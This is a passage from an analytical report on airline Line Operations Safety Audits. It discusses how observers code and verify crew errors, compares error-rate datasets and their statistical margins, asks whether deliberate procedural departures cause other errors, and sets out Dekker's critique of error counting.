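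The codes also leave out the captain's reason. He was trying to have the aircraft stable early, which airlines normally encourage. Only the narrative shows that he broke the rule to do this, and that the real lapse was failing to tell the controller, whom he could have asked for a lower speed.

### Checking the codes

An analyst reads every narrative and checks the codes against it, adding any the observer missed and correcting any that are wrong. At audits run with the LOSA Collaborative, the Collaborative's own analysts do this, which helps keep the coding consistent across airlines.

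The records then go to a verification roundtable, usually three or four people from the airline's departments and the pilots' association. The FAA bars observers from taking part. The group compares the recorded errors with the airline's manuals and deletes any that did not break a written rule. For example, if an observer recorded a missed callout on approach but the airline does not require that callout, the group deletes the error. Merritt and Klinect write that airline representatives must then sign off on the data before the final analysis begins. According to ICAO, preparing the data typically takes longer than collecting it.

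The roundtable makes the results harder for managers and pilots to dismiss, because their own representatives have approved them. It also lets people with an interest in the results decide what gets counted. A fleet manager might argue against counting an embarrassing error, though the pilots' representatives and outside analysts could object.

Results are hard to pool across airlines because each airline is measured against its own manual. If one airline requires a callout at 1,000 feet above the runway and another does not, two crews could fly identical approaches in silence and only the first airline's crew would have made an error. An airline with more rules therefore gives its pilots more ways to depart from them. Merritt and Klinect consider the quality checks strict enough for the archive to provide industry averages, but airlines' rules still differ even when the coding is consistent.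 Comparisons of undesired aircraft states are probably more reliable, since a landing far from the centreline is much the same event at every airline.

ICAO, the FAA, and Merritt and Klinect give no figure for how often two observers on the same flight would record the same errors. An analyst who corrects the codes can check how an observer classified an event, but cannot know about events the observer missed. Airlines could get a rough figure from training, where every observer codes the same written cases or videos. Agreement there would probably be higher than in a cockpit, because a written case already mentions the important event, while an observer in a cockpit can easily overlook a pilot's missed callout.

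### One-off and continuous audits

The FAA's circular describes an audit as a time-limited project. It recommends finishing all observations within one to three months if possible, or else "the impact of LOSA will be lost". Airlines can now also buy a continuous version. The LOSA Collaborative's *What is the difference between a Continuous and Snapshot LOSA?* compares the two.

A snapshot audit usually takes six months. One roundtable checks all the data, and managers get the results in a single presentation, which the Collaborative calls an "organizational jolt". In a continuous audit, the airline's own staff do more of the work, several roundtables check the data in batches, and managers can follow the results on a dashboard.

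A continuous audit would show a problem sooner and could cover every season, whereas a snapshot taken in summer may include no icing. But the Collaborative warns that observers who stay on the team are susceptible to groupthink, while one-time observers bring a fresh perspective. If long-serving observers gradually stop noting a common shortcut, crews will appear to have improved. An airline could guard against this by regularly bringing in outsiders and by giving its observers the same test cases each year.

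A single audit is enough for some questions. Two regional carriers with different procedures merged to form the Australian airline Regional Express, and their crews began flying together in November 2003. Eames-Brown (2007) explains in *Regional Airline Line Operations Safety Audit* that the airline wanted a baseline that would reveal remaining differences in how the two groups worked, which formal checks usually miss. Cost had largely kept smaller airlines from holding such audits, but an Australian government grant paid for part of this one.

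Airlines now use both approaches, but it is unclear how many use each. The LOSA Collaborative sells both. According to Baines Simmons' *LOSA frequently asked questions*, some airlines audit every year and others hold smaller "mini-LOSAs" more often. Neither company names those airlines.

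## Working out how often crews depart from procedure

Published figures on how often airline crews make errors vary widely. The share of flights with at least one error ranges from 64 percent to nearly all, and the average number of errors per flight ranges from less than one to 15. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in how observers count errors rather than in how pilots fly.

### The main datasets

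The oldest figures come from three airlines that the University of Texas group audited in the 1990s. Observers watched 314 flights, saw at least one error on 64 percent of them, and recorded an average of 1.84 errors per flight (cited in Dismukes and Berman, 2010, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*). Helmreich and colleagues gave averages of 0.86, 1.9 and 2.5 errors per flight for the three airlines, and warned that the data varied too much to represent industry norms.

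The much larger archive for 2002 to 2006, the source of the 80 percent figure, covers 4,532 flights from 25 audits. Observers recorded 13,675 errors on those flights. According to Merritt and Klinect, about half were procedural errors, a third were aircraft handling errors and a sixth were communication errors.

In the 2013 archive, 49 percent of flights included a deliberate departure, and Werfelman also reports that nearly all flights included some crew error. Counting deliberate departures as errors, the average must have been at least 3.5 per flight, because the 51 percent of flights without a deliberate departure averaged 2.1 unintentional errors and the other 49 percent averaged at least 3.9 in addition to the deliberate ones.

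Two smaller datasets come from single organisations. IranAir held its first audit over three months in 2009. Darby (2012) reports in *Drawing the Line* that its observers recorded at least one error on 94 percent of flights and as many as 20 on one flight. The most recent figures here are from Air Mobility Command, the part of the US Air Force that flies transport and tanker aircraft. Cord and Powell analysed 700 of its flights from 2019 to 2023 in *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety* and found a deliberate departure from procedure on 40 percent. Cord works in the command's safety office, and Powell works for the contractor that supports its audits.

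| Dataset | Flights | Flights with any error | Errors per flight | Flights with a deliberate departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas audits, 1990s | 314 | 64% | 1.84 | – |
| Archive, 2002–2006 | 4,532 | about 80% | 3.0 | – |
| Archive as of 2013 | over 20,000 | nearly all | at least 3.5 | 49% |
| IranAir, 2009 | at least 10 per fleet | 94% | – | – |
| Air Mobility Command, 2019–2023 | 700 | – | – | 40% |

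A dash marks a figure missing from these accounts. Other airlines have results of their own, but they rarely publish them.

None of the columns measures exactly how often crews break written procedures. The error columns also count other mistakes, such as misheard radio instructions. If half of the errors in the 2002–2006 archive were procedural, crews made about 1.5 procedural errors per flight. The column for deliberate departures leaves out steps that pilots forgot, and it depends on observers judging intent correctly.

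### Shares of flights and errors per flight

Dividing 13,675 errors by 4,532 flights gives an average of 3.02 errors per flight. A typical crew may not make three errors, though, because the average doesn't show how the errors are spread across flights. Suppose observers record 30 errors over ten flights at each of two airlines. At the first airline every crew makes three errors, and at the second a single crew makes all 30. Both airlines average three errors per flight, but the share of flights with an error is 100 percent at the first and 10 percent at the second.

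The real flights lie between these extremes. If errors fell on flights at random, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for randomly scattered events, would give the share of flights with no errors as e^(−3.02), or about 5 percent. Observers recorded no errors on 20 percent of flights, so the errors are clustered. Flights with at least one error averaged about 3.8. The Texas audits show the same pattern. Their average of 1.84 errors per flight would leave about 16 percent of flights free of errors by chance, but 36 percent had none.

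Bunching could mean that some crews are less careful than others, that some airlines have more errors, or that some observers write down more. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

Airlines therefore look at both measures. Klinect's *LOSA Data Analysis*, a set of slides for a seminar in Mexico City, gives an example in which crews made checklist errors on 20 percent of flights and errors in communicating with people outside the cockpit also on 20 percent. Observers counted 88 checklist errors and 72 communication errors, so checklist errors recurred more often within a flight.

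Another measure is the share of *errors* that are deliberate. At one airline in the 1990s, Helmreich and colleagues found that 17 percent of errors were deliberate in one fleet and 53 percent in another. The 53 percent isn't directly comparable with the 49 percent in the 2013 archive, which is a share of flights. A fleet whose crews make very few errors, half of them deliberate, might have a deliberate departure from procedure on only one flight in ten.

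### How 80 percent, 94 percent and "nearly all" can all be right

Airlines with more written rules will have errors on a larger share of their flights, even if their pilots are equally careful. Suppose crews everywhere get 1 percent of required steps wrong, independently of each other. At an airline with 160 steps per flight, the chance of a flight with no errors is 0.99^160, or 20 percent, so 80 percent of flights have an error. At an airline with 280 steps, 94 percent of flights have one. Real steps differ in difficulty, and errors bunch together, so these numbers are not estimates for real airlines. But they show that the gap between the archive and IranAir could exist even if IranAir's pilots were just as careful.

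Observers also differ in how much they notice. If a crew makes three errors and the observer has an even chance of noticing each one, the observer will miss all three one time in eight and record a flight without errors. In Dismukes and Berman's study, Berman, an airline pilot, did all the observing and recorded more checklist and procedure deviations on the aircraft and procedures he knew best. This suggests that airlines that follow the FAA's advice to send pilots to watch unfamiliar fleets will get lower counts.

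IranAir's figures may reflect this kind of difference too. Its observers recorded an average of 2.19 threats per flight, compared with 4.2 in the 2002–2006 archive, yet they recorded errors on more flights. The airline's crews may have made more errors in easier conditions, but its observers, whose records the airline's own committee checked, may also have distinguished threats from errors differently from those who worked with the LOSA Collaborative.

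Changes in the coding rules, and differences in how strictly each airline's roundtable deletes errors, can also move the figures.

There is little evidence that crews deviate more on longer flights. Dismukes and Berman found no correlation between the length of a flight and the number of deviations. Only 8 percent of deviations happened in cruise, which is usually the longest phase. A longer flight mostly gives the crew more time between tasks, with few extra tasks. Half of the flights in their study lasted 1.3 hours or less, though, so the results are weak evidence about flights across oceans.

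"Nearly all" is the vaguest of the three figures. About 900 of the flights from 2002 to 2006 had no recorded error. If those flights were still in the archive in 2013, they made up 4 or 5 percent of it, so at most about 95 or 96 percent of all flights can have had a recorded error. The share could be close to that limit only if observers recorded errors on almost every flight added after 2006.

Crews probably did not get that much worse in seven years. Merritt and Klinect reported that about 35 percent of flights involved an undesired aircraft state and 5 percent an unstable approach. In 2013 the figures were about 35 and 4 percent. These events are easier to see than small errors, and an unstable approach is defined by numerical limits. If crews had become much more careless, both would probably have risen too. More likely, observers got better at recording small errors, or Klinect was speaking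 loosely.

When nearly every flight has an error, the share of flights with any error is not useful, because it can hardly rise further and doesn't show which errors crews make. The share with a particular kind of error is more informative. One airline in Klinect's slides had checklist errors on 50 percent of flights in its first audit and 24 percent in its second, while its share of flights with any error might barely have changed.

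### Which departures are most common

The datasets are more consistent on the kinds of errors than on the totals. In the 2002–2006 archive, checklist errors were the most common procedural errors, closely followed by callout and cross-check errors. Briefing errors were less common. By 2013, observers had recorded checklist errors on 26 percent of flights, mostly before departure.

Klinect's example of a single airline has a slightly different order:

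| Type of procedural error | Share of flights |
|---|---|
| Callout | 32% |
| Checklist | 20% |
| Cross-check | 18% |
| Briefing | 15% |
| One pilot doing the other's tasks | 10% |
| Documentation | 4% |

Deliberate departures involve mostly the same tasks. According to Werfelman, the most common ones in the archive were:

- omitting altitude callouts;
- running checklists from memory;
- continuing to land when the rules required the crew to break off the approach;
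- changing the autopilot's guidance settings while flying by hand, which is normally the other pilot's job;
- starting the tasks for taxiing while the aircraft was still on the runway.

Air Mobility Command crews' deliberate departures also mostly involved checklists and which pilot does what. Military and airline crews have different rules and employers, so this similarity suggests that these habits are common among pilots generally, not just at a few airlines.

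The agreement may partly reflect what observers can detect. They can easily notice a missed callout or a pilot reciting a checklist without holding the card, but it is much harder to tell whether a pilot who said "checked" read the instrument. Dismukes and Berman had to judge this by which way the pilot's head was turned. They acknowledged that some pilots may look towards an instrument without reading it, and that others may read it out of the corner of an eye. LOSA figures therefore probably understate failures to look compared with failures to speak.

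### How large the margin of error is

An audit observes only some of an airline's flights, so its percentages would differ somewhat if the observers had happened to ride on other flights. For a random sample of independent flights, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of flights with the departure from procedure and n is the number of flights observed. With 50 flights and a true share of 50 percent, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 50), or about 14 percentage points. An airline whose crews deliberately break a procedure on half of its flights could easily get an audit result of 40 or 60 percent.

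The FAA's minimum is 50 flights for each fleet. ICAO suggests observing 30 crews in a smaller fleet, which gives a margin of error of 18 percentage points. IranAir set a minimum of 10 for each of its fleets, which gives a margin of about 31 points, although the formula is only rough for such small samples. An airline would need to observe about 385 flights to get the margin down to 5 points, because halving the margin takes four times as many flights.

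The difference between two results has a larger margin of error than either result alone, because both are uncertain. If the airline in Klinect's slides had observed only 50 flights in each audit, the drop in checklist errors from 50 to 24 percent would have had a margin of about 18 points. That drop would still be too large to attribute to chance, but a drop from 50 to 40 percent would not be. An airline that observes 50 flights in each of five fleets can't reliably rank the fleets by small differences.

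The formula also assumes that flights are independent, but flights with the same crew or the same observer are not. A strict observer, for example, raises the count on every flight he or she watches.

Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample of n flights to an "effective" size, n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where m is the number of flights per observer and ρ measures how alike one observer's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different observers) to 1 (identical). If five observers watch ten flights each and ρ is a modest 0.1, the 50 flights count as only about 26 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 14 to about 19 points. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and airlines could estimate the real value from their own records by checking whether some observers consistently record more errors than others.

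By the simple formula, the 80 percent in the 2002–2006 archive has a margin of error of about 1 point, and Air Mobility Command's 40 percent has a margin of about 4. But flights at the same airline resemble each other, so the archive's real margin is larger. If ρ were just 0.05 within each of the 25 audits, the margin would be nearly 4 points.

The formula also does not cover errors that affect every flight in the same direction, such as crews behaving better under observation. The 9-point gap between Air Mobility Command and the 2013 archive is too large to be chance variation in the military sample, but it doesn't show that Air Force crews are more disciplined, because their manuals and observers are different. Observing more flights would not remove these differences or the errors that affect every flight.

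### A count by one experienced observer

Dismukes, a NASA researcher, and Berman counted deviations differently. Berman, who had often worked as a LOSA observer, rode on 60 flights at three airlines between 2005 and 2008, 39 of them as part of a LOSA. On the other 21, crews received a similar letter, signed by the company and the union. No crew refused. Berman studied the airline's manual before each flight, took notes during it and wrote a narrative afterwards. The researchers then coded every deviation they could find in the narratives, however small.

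They counted 899 deviations, an average of 15.0 per flight and about five times the average in the 2002–2006 archive. Every flight had at least one, and the most on any one flight was 38. The median was 13.5, lower than the average because a minority of flights had very many deviations.

| Category | Deviations | Average per flight | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 391 | 6.5 | Late or omitted callout (211) |
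| Other procedures for operating the aircraft | 314 | 5.2 | Systems set incorrectly (62) |
| Checklists | 194 | 3.2 | Setting items while reading the checklist (48) |

In that last type, the airline expected a pilot to set the switches in a fixed order and then read the checklist to confirm the most important ones. Some pilots skipped the first step and set each item as they read it out. The checklist then no longer served as a second check, and the pilot might never set items that were in the sequence but not on the checklist. In 43 other cases, a pilot gave the response without checking the item properly. Only 17 of the 194 checklist deviations involved reciting a checklist from memory, even though Klinect used that as his standard example of a deliberate departure.

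The gap between 15 and 3 comes mostly from what the observers counted and where they directed their attention. Dismukes and Berman deliberately recorded trivial deviations, including some that were unavoidable. For example, they counted an altitude callout as late even if the pilot had been listening to a controller at the time. They also concentrated on checklists and monitoring, where small lapses are frequent, while an ordinary LOSA observer also has to record threats and rate the crew.

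LOSA's practice of counting repeated omissions as one error explains a smaller part of the gap. The most common deviation, which happened about 140 times, was missing or delaying the "1,000 feet to go" call that a pilot makes shortly before the aircraft levels off. If Berman had counted it at most once per flight, the average would have fallen from 15.0 deviations to 13.7 or lower. Merging other repeated deviations would reduce it further, but probably not to 3.

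The study also helps explain why errors bunch together on some flights. Crews who made more deviations before takeoff tended to make more afterwards, with a correlation of 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. Dismukes and Berman took this as a sign that some crews follow procedures more strictly than others, though it might partly reflect how alert Berman was on a given day. Crews on their first day of flying together made 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews, so an audit's result may depend on how many newly paired crews it includes.

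The study had only one observer, so nobody can check how many deviations another person would have recorded. Its 60 flights are too few to describe the industry, especially since 37 were at one airline and only two at another. The study is better evidence of how much a determined observer can find than of how often the average crew makes an error.

Berman and Dismukes did not separate deliberate deviations from accidental ones, because they could rarely infer intent with confidence. This is a reason for caution about the 49 percent in the LOSA archive, because the archive's observers could not tell what pilots were thinking any better than Berman could, and many had less experience.

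### How many chances a crew had

A crew carries out hundreds of steps on a flight, so fifteen deviations do not necessarily mean it was careless. Dismukes and Berman counted 197 items on one airline's ten checklists for one type of aircraft, treating the prompts that one pilot reads out and the responses to them as separate items. Crews averaged 3.2 checklist deviations per flight, or about 1.6 percent of items.

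The researchers themselves estimated that the rate was probably well under 1 percent. They counted several opportunities for error on each item, because a pilot can get it wrong in several ways, such as not responding, using the wrong words or not looking. Neither answer is wrong, but the same 3.2 deviations can look two or three times as frequent depending on what counts as an opportunity.

An overall rate also hides large differences between phases of flight. The table below divides the checklist deviations in each phase by the number of items that the crews would have read on 60 flights. The results are approximate because the item counts come from one type of aircraft, while the deviations come from all six types in the study.

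| Phase of flight | Checklist items per flight | Deviations on 60 flights | Deviations per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before taxi | 80 | 83 | 1.7 |
| Taxi out | 22 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Climb | 9 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Descent | 19 | 33 | 2.9 |
| Approach | 22 | 30 | 2.3 |
| Taxi in | 22 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Parking | 23 | 11 | 0.8 |

Crews made by far the most checklist deviations before taxi, mainly because they had so many items to read then. Per item, they deviated more often during descent than before taxi, and about six times as often as during taxi in.

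The "1,000 feet to go" call is at the other extreme. Dismukes and Berman estimated that crews missed it about a third of the time. About 140 misses at that rate imply some 420 occasions, or seven per flight. Missing the call twice is slightly better than average on a flight with seven level-offs, but on a flight with two it means missing every call. A LOSA observer might code either flight's misses as a single deliberate departure.

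LOSA observers record crews' errors but do not count the steps crews carry out correctly, so the archive cannot provide such rates. Airlines could estimate some of them from their own manuals, which list every checklist item and required callout. The number of other steps varies by flight. Altitude calls, for example, depend on how often controllers make the aircraft level off, so somebody would have to count them in the cockpit or from the flight recorder.

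## Judging how much the departures matter

Most of the errors that observers record do no visible harm on the flight. According to Merritt and Klinect, about 19 percent of the errors in the 2002–2006 archive put the aircraft in an undesired state, and 6 percent led to another error.

At three errors per flight, crews mismanage about three errors for every four flights. Undesired aircraft states occurred on about a third of flights, but the term covers events as different as straying onto a runway, landing firmly and taxiing too fast. The most common kind, on about 9 percent of flights, was an aircraft system in the wrong setting, such as the anti-ice system in icing conditions. Merritt and Klinect do not grade these states by severity, so readers cannot tell how many flights came close to an accident.

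Crews also can't take credit for every error that ended well. They missed or did not act on roughly 45 percent of errors. Even if every mismanaged error were in this group, about 20 percent of all errors would still have ended harmlessly without any action by the crew. Sometimes another safeguard worked, sometimes the crew was lucky, and sometimes the omitted step happened not to matter, as when a pilot misses an altitude callout but the autopilot levels off where it should.

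### Procedural errors and handling errors

Some types of error go wrong much more often than others. Merritt and Klinect give each type's share of all errors and its share of the mismanaged ones. Applied to 100 typical errors, of which 25 go wrong, the shares work out as follows:

| Type of error | Errors | Mismanaged | Chance of going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 50 | just under 6 | about 1 in 8 |
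| Aircraft handling | 33 | about 19 | more than half |
| Communication | 17 | under 1 | less than 1 in 15 |

Much of the contrast in this table comes from the definitions, though an airline that looked only at the table would spend its training time on aircraft handling and worry less about checklists and callouts. Merritt and Klinect give deviations in speed, height or direction as examples of undesired aircraft states, and also as examples of handling errors when a pilot is flying by hand. A handling error therefore often becomes an undesired state almost as soon as it is large enough for the observer to record. Werfelman reported that, in a 2013 talk, Klinect said 81 percent of speed deviations during hand flying were mismanaged.

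Skipping a checklist item does harm only if something was already wrong and nobody finds it another way. Suppose crews skip the item for the wing flaps on 1,000 flights, and the flaps are set correctly on 999 of them. Observers would record 999 harmless errors, and the remaining flight might try to take off with the flaps set wrong. The low rate of mismanagement would be accurate, but it would be poor evidence of whether the item is worth reading.

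Observers may also attribute the harm to a different error. On ICAO's specimen form, for example, the crew forgot to set the speed markers and skipped the checklist item that would have revealed this. The observer coded the skipped item as inconsequential and the forgotten markers as the error with consequences. If observers often code this way, the 1 in 8 figure understates how much procedural errors contribute.

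Checklist errors made up 5 percent of all mismanaged errors, or about 170 cases in 4,532 flights. That is about one for every 27 flights, which is not negligible because the only purpose of a checklist is to catch mistakes.

Crews also mismanaged errors more often during descent, approach and landing, about a third of the time compared with about a fifth during the rest of the flight. Those three phases accounted for about 40 percent of all errors but 55 percent of mismanaged ones. Crews have less time to recover close to the ground, but they also fly by hand more often there, so the difference between phases overlaps with the difference between types of error.

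### Deliberate departures as a warning sign

Crews mismanaged about 20 percent of the deliberate departures in the 2013 archive. This is slightly below the 25 percent for all errors in the earlier archive, so breaking a rule on purpose does not seem unusually dangerous in itself. Most deliberate departures are procedural errors, and the rate for procedural errors overall is lower, at 1 in 8. But observers count several omissions of the same callout as one deliberate error, which gives that error several chances to be mismanaged.

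Klinect's stronger evidence concerns everything else that happened on the same flight. He divided the archive's flights by how many deliberate departures the observer had recorded and compared the number of unintentional errors:

| Deliberate departures on the flight | Average unintentional errors |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| One | 3.9 |
| Two or more | 7.5 |

Flights in all three groups had about the same average number of threats, so more frequent bad weather or awkward instructions from controllers can't easily explain the difference. The threats may still have differed in severity, which the count does not measure.

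The Air Force figures look more reassuring. Cord and Powell found a mismanaged deliberate departure on only 10 percent of the 700 Air Mobility Command flights observed, and wrote that these departures rarely led to undesired states. They concluded that the risk was low, while Klinect called his 20 percent the real problem.

The two results are closer than they look, because one is a share of flights and the other a share of errors. Air Mobility Command observers recorded a deliberate departure on 40 percent of flights, and crews mismanaged one on a quarter of those, or 10 percent of all flights. If each deliberate departure has a 20 percent chance of being mismanaged, and these flights average about 1.3 of them, we would expect roughly a quarter of the flights to have a mismanaged one.

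The definitions may differ, however. Klinect goes only by the outcome, while Cord and Powell describe mismanaged errors as ones the crew does not recognise, trap or correct. Taken literally, their description would include nearly every deliberate departure, since a crew that skips a step on purpose seldom goes back to do it. They probably applied a narrower rule. They also give no number for "rarely".

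Cord and Powell do not report how many accidental errors crews made on flights with deliberate departures, so their analysis neither supports nor contradicts Klinect's main finding. A skipped callout could be harmless on nearly every flight and still be a reliable sign that the crew is making other errors.

### Whether one departure leads to another

Deliberate departures from procedure could plausibly cause accidental errors. A crew that recites the checklist from memory may leave out an item and miss a wrong setting, and a crew that stops making callouts may lose track of the aircraft's height. Chatting below 10,000 feet can distract both pilots from a controller's call.

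But the same pattern would appear if some crews were simply less careful than others. Imagine two kinds of crew:

- 70 percent of crews average 0.4 deliberate departures and 1.5 accidental errors per flight.
- 30 percent average 2 deliberate departures and 9 accidental errors per flight.

Suppose also that within each kind, deliberate departures and accidental errors are unrelated, so that skipping a checklist never makes an accidental error more likely. If deliberate departures occur at random (following the Poisson distribution), 49 percent of all flights will have at least one. Flights with none will average 2.1 accidental errors, those with one 3.8, and those with two or more 7.5.

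These are almost exactly Klinect's figures. The inputs were chosen to fit, so they are not estimates of how real crews differ, but they show that his result could arise without any causal effect. Real crews do differ. Dismukes and Berman found that crews with more deviations before takeoff also had more afterwards, and Werfelman reports that crews with poor or marginal ratings for monitoring were twice as likely to have mismanaged errors and undesired aircraft states.

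The two groups in the example could be airlines with longer and shorter rulebooks instead of crews. Merritt and Klinect write that high rates of deliberate noncompliance often indicate too many procedures. The groups could also be strict and lenient observers, and an observer who has just seen a pilot ignore a rule may start watching that pilot more closely.

Inferring intent from repetition adds to this, because it tends to label careless crews' departures as intentional. Flights with more climbs and descents in stages also give crews more callouts to miss.

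Mistakes could cause departures from procedure rather than result from them. A crew that has made several mistakes and fallen behind may skip a briefing to catch up.

Airlines and researchers could separate some of these explanations with data that observers already collect:

- **Timing within the flight.** If skipping steps causes errors, accidental errors should rise after the deliberate departure. If the crew was careless from the start, they should be just as frequent before it. If the crew was catching up, they should come mostly before it.
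- **The content of the errors.** Analysts could read the narratives and count how many accidental errors the skipped step would have caught. A missed altitude callout can't explain a wrong radio frequency.
- **Comparisons within one airline and one observer.** If the gap shrinks a lot when analysts compare only flights that the same observer watched at the same airline, differences between observers or rulebooks explain much of it.
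- **Counts per opportunity.** Analysts would divide missed callouts by the number of callouts the flight required.

It would also help to follow the same pilots over many flights, which is the most direct way to check whether some are consistently less careful. This is not possible because observers do not record names, a protection that makes crews willing to be observed.

What an airline should do depends on which explanation is right. If skipping checklists causes other errors, persuading crews to read them would prevent those errors too. If careless crews both skip checklists and make the other errors, persuading them would improve checklist use but might leave many of the other errors in place, although deliberate departures would still help the airline find the fleets that need attention. Both explanations are probably partly true. The causal one seems likeliest for checklists and cross-checks,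 which exist to catch errors, but the gap between 7.5 and 2.1 is much larger than a few missing checks would be likely to produce.

### Why no audit links departures to accidents

The obvious test would be to see whether flights with departures from procedure have more accidents. The numbers make this impossible. IATA (2026), the airlines' international trade association, counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Its average for 2021 to 2025 was 1.27. At the 2025 rate, the number of accidents to expect on 20,000 observed flights is:

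20,000 × 1.32 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.026

An archive of 20,000 flights would have to be about 38 times larger to have an expected count of one accident. IATA's count includes any accident that does major damage costing over $1 million or 10 percent of the aircraft's insured-type reserve value, whichever is lower, and tail strikes were among the most common accidents in 2025. Only eight of the 51 accidents killed anyone, so the expected number of fatal accidents in an archive that size is about 0.004.

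The archive's flights took place before 2014, when flying was somewhat more dangerous. Even at five times the 2025 accident rate, though, we would expect only 0.13 accidents in the archive, so the absence of any is no evidence that departures are safe. By a standard rule of thumb, 20,000 flights without an accident imply only that the rate is probably below 3 in 20,000, or 150 per million, which is more than 100 times the actual rate.

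Comparing the accident rates of flights with and without deliberate departures takes far more data. Suppose deliberate departures doubled the risk of an accident and occurred on 49 percent of flights. About 66 percent of accidents would then happen on those flights, compared with 49 percent if departures had no effect. Researchers would need about 67 accidents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. At the 2025 accident rate, they would have to observe about 51 million flights, more than the world's airlines flew that year.

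LOSA's developers get around this by using undesired aircraft states as a stand-in for accidents. But if 35 percent of flights have one and accidents happen 1.32 times per million flights, then at most one in about 265,000 flights with an undesired state ends in an accident. An audit counts both firm landings and wrong runways as undesired states, though they almost certainly differ in how often they lead to accidents. An audit can show that certain errors lead to undesired states, but the idea that fewer undesired states would mean fewer accidents is an assumption, though a reasonable one for states such as being on the wrong runway.

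Helmreich and colleagues cited earlier work that implicated crew error in about two-thirds of crashes, and added that almost all accidents also have causes elsewhere in the system. Audit observers find errors on 80 percent or more of ordinary flights. Errors appear to be less common on flights that crash because investigators count only those that helped to cause the crash, while observers count every error they see.

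A fair comparison would apply the same definitions to accident flights and ordinary flights. Suppose analysts applied LOSA's codes to cockpit recordings from accident flights and found a deliberate departure on 75 percent of them, compared with 49 percent of ordinary flights. The odds would be 3 to 1 for accident flights and about 0.96 to 1 for ordinary ones, so a deliberate departure would be associated with roughly three times the risk of an accident. This method would need only dozens of accidents instead of millions of observed flights, because the audits supply the figure for ordinary flights. It would not prove that the departures caused the accidents. Analysts would also have to code the recordings without knowing how the flight ended, and they would miss anything that made no sound.

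Parts of this approach exist. Merritt and Klinect mention an IATA task force that analysed accidents, incidents and normal flights with the same threat and error categories. For example, it could compare accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway with precursors of such accidents in the LOSA archive. They report no results.

### Whether counting errors measures safety at all

Some researchers reject judging safety by counting errors. In *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* (2007), Dekker argued against it with a deliberately absurd calculation. Medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year, and the country had 700,000 doctors. Gun accidents killed 1,500, and it had 80 million gun owners. By this calculation, a doctor was about 7,500 times more likely than a gun owner to kill somebody by mistake. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is useless, partly because doctors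 treat people who are already ill.

Dekker, then a professor of human factors at Lund University, included LOSA among the methods he criticised. He objected, among other things, that what counts as an error depends on who is watching. He cites a 2001 study by Hollnagel and Amalberti, in which pairs of psychologists and air traffic controllers watched other controllers at work and recorded errors with the same method. Despite having the same training, the two groups recorded different numbers and kinds of errors, and very few errors appeared in both sets of notes. Psychologists tended to blame memory or attention, while controllers blamed equipment, staffing or lack of time. The controllers being watched said both groups were wrong, and that many of the "errors" were deliberate strategies for handling problems they had seen coming.

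His other main objection is that nobody has shown that fewer errors mean more safety, a connection he called "a folk model, at best". He argued that written procedures only partly describe how skilled people keep a system safe, so departing from them does not necessarily increase danger.

Some of LOSA's own early data support him on this point. In 1999, Helmreich and colleagues published the following results for three airlines. The last column is the product of the two before it.

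| Airline | Threats per flight | Errors per flight | Errors with consequences | Consequential errors per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3 | 0.86 | 18% | 0.15 |
| B | 2.5 | 1.9 | 25% | 0.48 |
| C | 0.4 | 2.5 | 7% | 0.18 |

Airline C has the most errors, almost three times as many as A, but it does about as well as A on errors with consequences. Airline B does much worse than either on that measure, so ranking the airlines by total errors would direct help to C instead of B.

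LOSA's defenders had answered part of this before Dekker wrote. In its 2002 manual, ICAO compared human error to a fever, a symptom of an illness rather than its cause. It called error an unavoidable part of human thinking and wrote that LOSA aims to improve working conditions, not the people. It also held that errors caught in time "do not exist" for practical purposes. On this view, the total number of errors was not meant to be a safety score, and observers should also study how crews cope successfully. The two sides are closer here than Dekker's tone suggests, though airlines do cite falling error counts as proof of progress. Continental, for example, pointed to better checklist use in its 2000 audit as a sign that it was improving.

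The defenders' answer on observers is weaker. Non-pilots made about 15 percent of Continental's observations. Don Gunther, the airline's director of human factors and safety, told the Flight Safety Foundation that their records differed very little from those of pilots, but he gave no figures. Continental also required the non-pilots to learn to land the aircraft in a simulator before observing, and trained them in the same categories as the pilots. People trained to see errors in the same way will tend to agree, but their agreement does not show that they are right about what matters. To measure how much observers' records overlap, two observers would have to record the same flight independently, as in the study Dekker cites.

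Dekker's argument is stronger against totals and comparisons between airlines than against counts of specific events with clear limits. Observers may disagree about whether a briefing was complete, but they should seldom disagree about whether an aircraft was 34 knots below its assigned speed, and flight-recorder data can resolve any dispute. His claim that there was no evidence for a link also came six years before Klinect presented the 2.1, 3.9 and 7.5 figures. Those figures do not refute him, since the same observer recorded both the deliberate departures and the other errors. A better test would be whether fleets with more observed errors also exceed more limits in their flight-recorder data.

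Dekker proposed studying how organisations think about risk instead of counting errors. For example, researchers could look at whether managers dismiss accidents at other companies because those companies seem different. He conceded that it is debatable whether these ways of thinking are any more real than errors. They are also harder to track over time, so an airline that relied on them alone would struggle to tell whether a change had worked.

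His point about the controllers' strategies is the most useful one for an airline reading its own results, because a crew that deliberately departed from procedure may, like the Boeing 777 captain, have had a reason that the code doesn't record.

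## Deciding whether to change the crew or the procedure

When crews skip a procedure, an airline has to decide whether to retrain the crews or rewrite the procedure. The FAA's rule of thumb is to look at how many crews make the same error. If 5 percent of observed crews make a callout error while descending to land, there may be a problem with those crews, but if 50 percent make it, the problem is more likely to be the callout. The callout may come at a bad moment, take too long, confuse pilots or compete with more important work.

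A few lapses can have separate causes, but when half of an airline's crews make the same one, the lapses probably share a cause.

### Where the rule of thumb goes wrong

A low overall rate can hide a bad procedure. Suppose half of the crews on one aircraft type miss a callout because it clashes with another task, and nobody misses it on the other types. If that type makes 10 percent of the airline's flights, the overall rate is 5 percent, and the airline would wrongly try to change the crews if it followed the rule of thumb. An airline should therefore work out the rate for each fleet before applying the rule.

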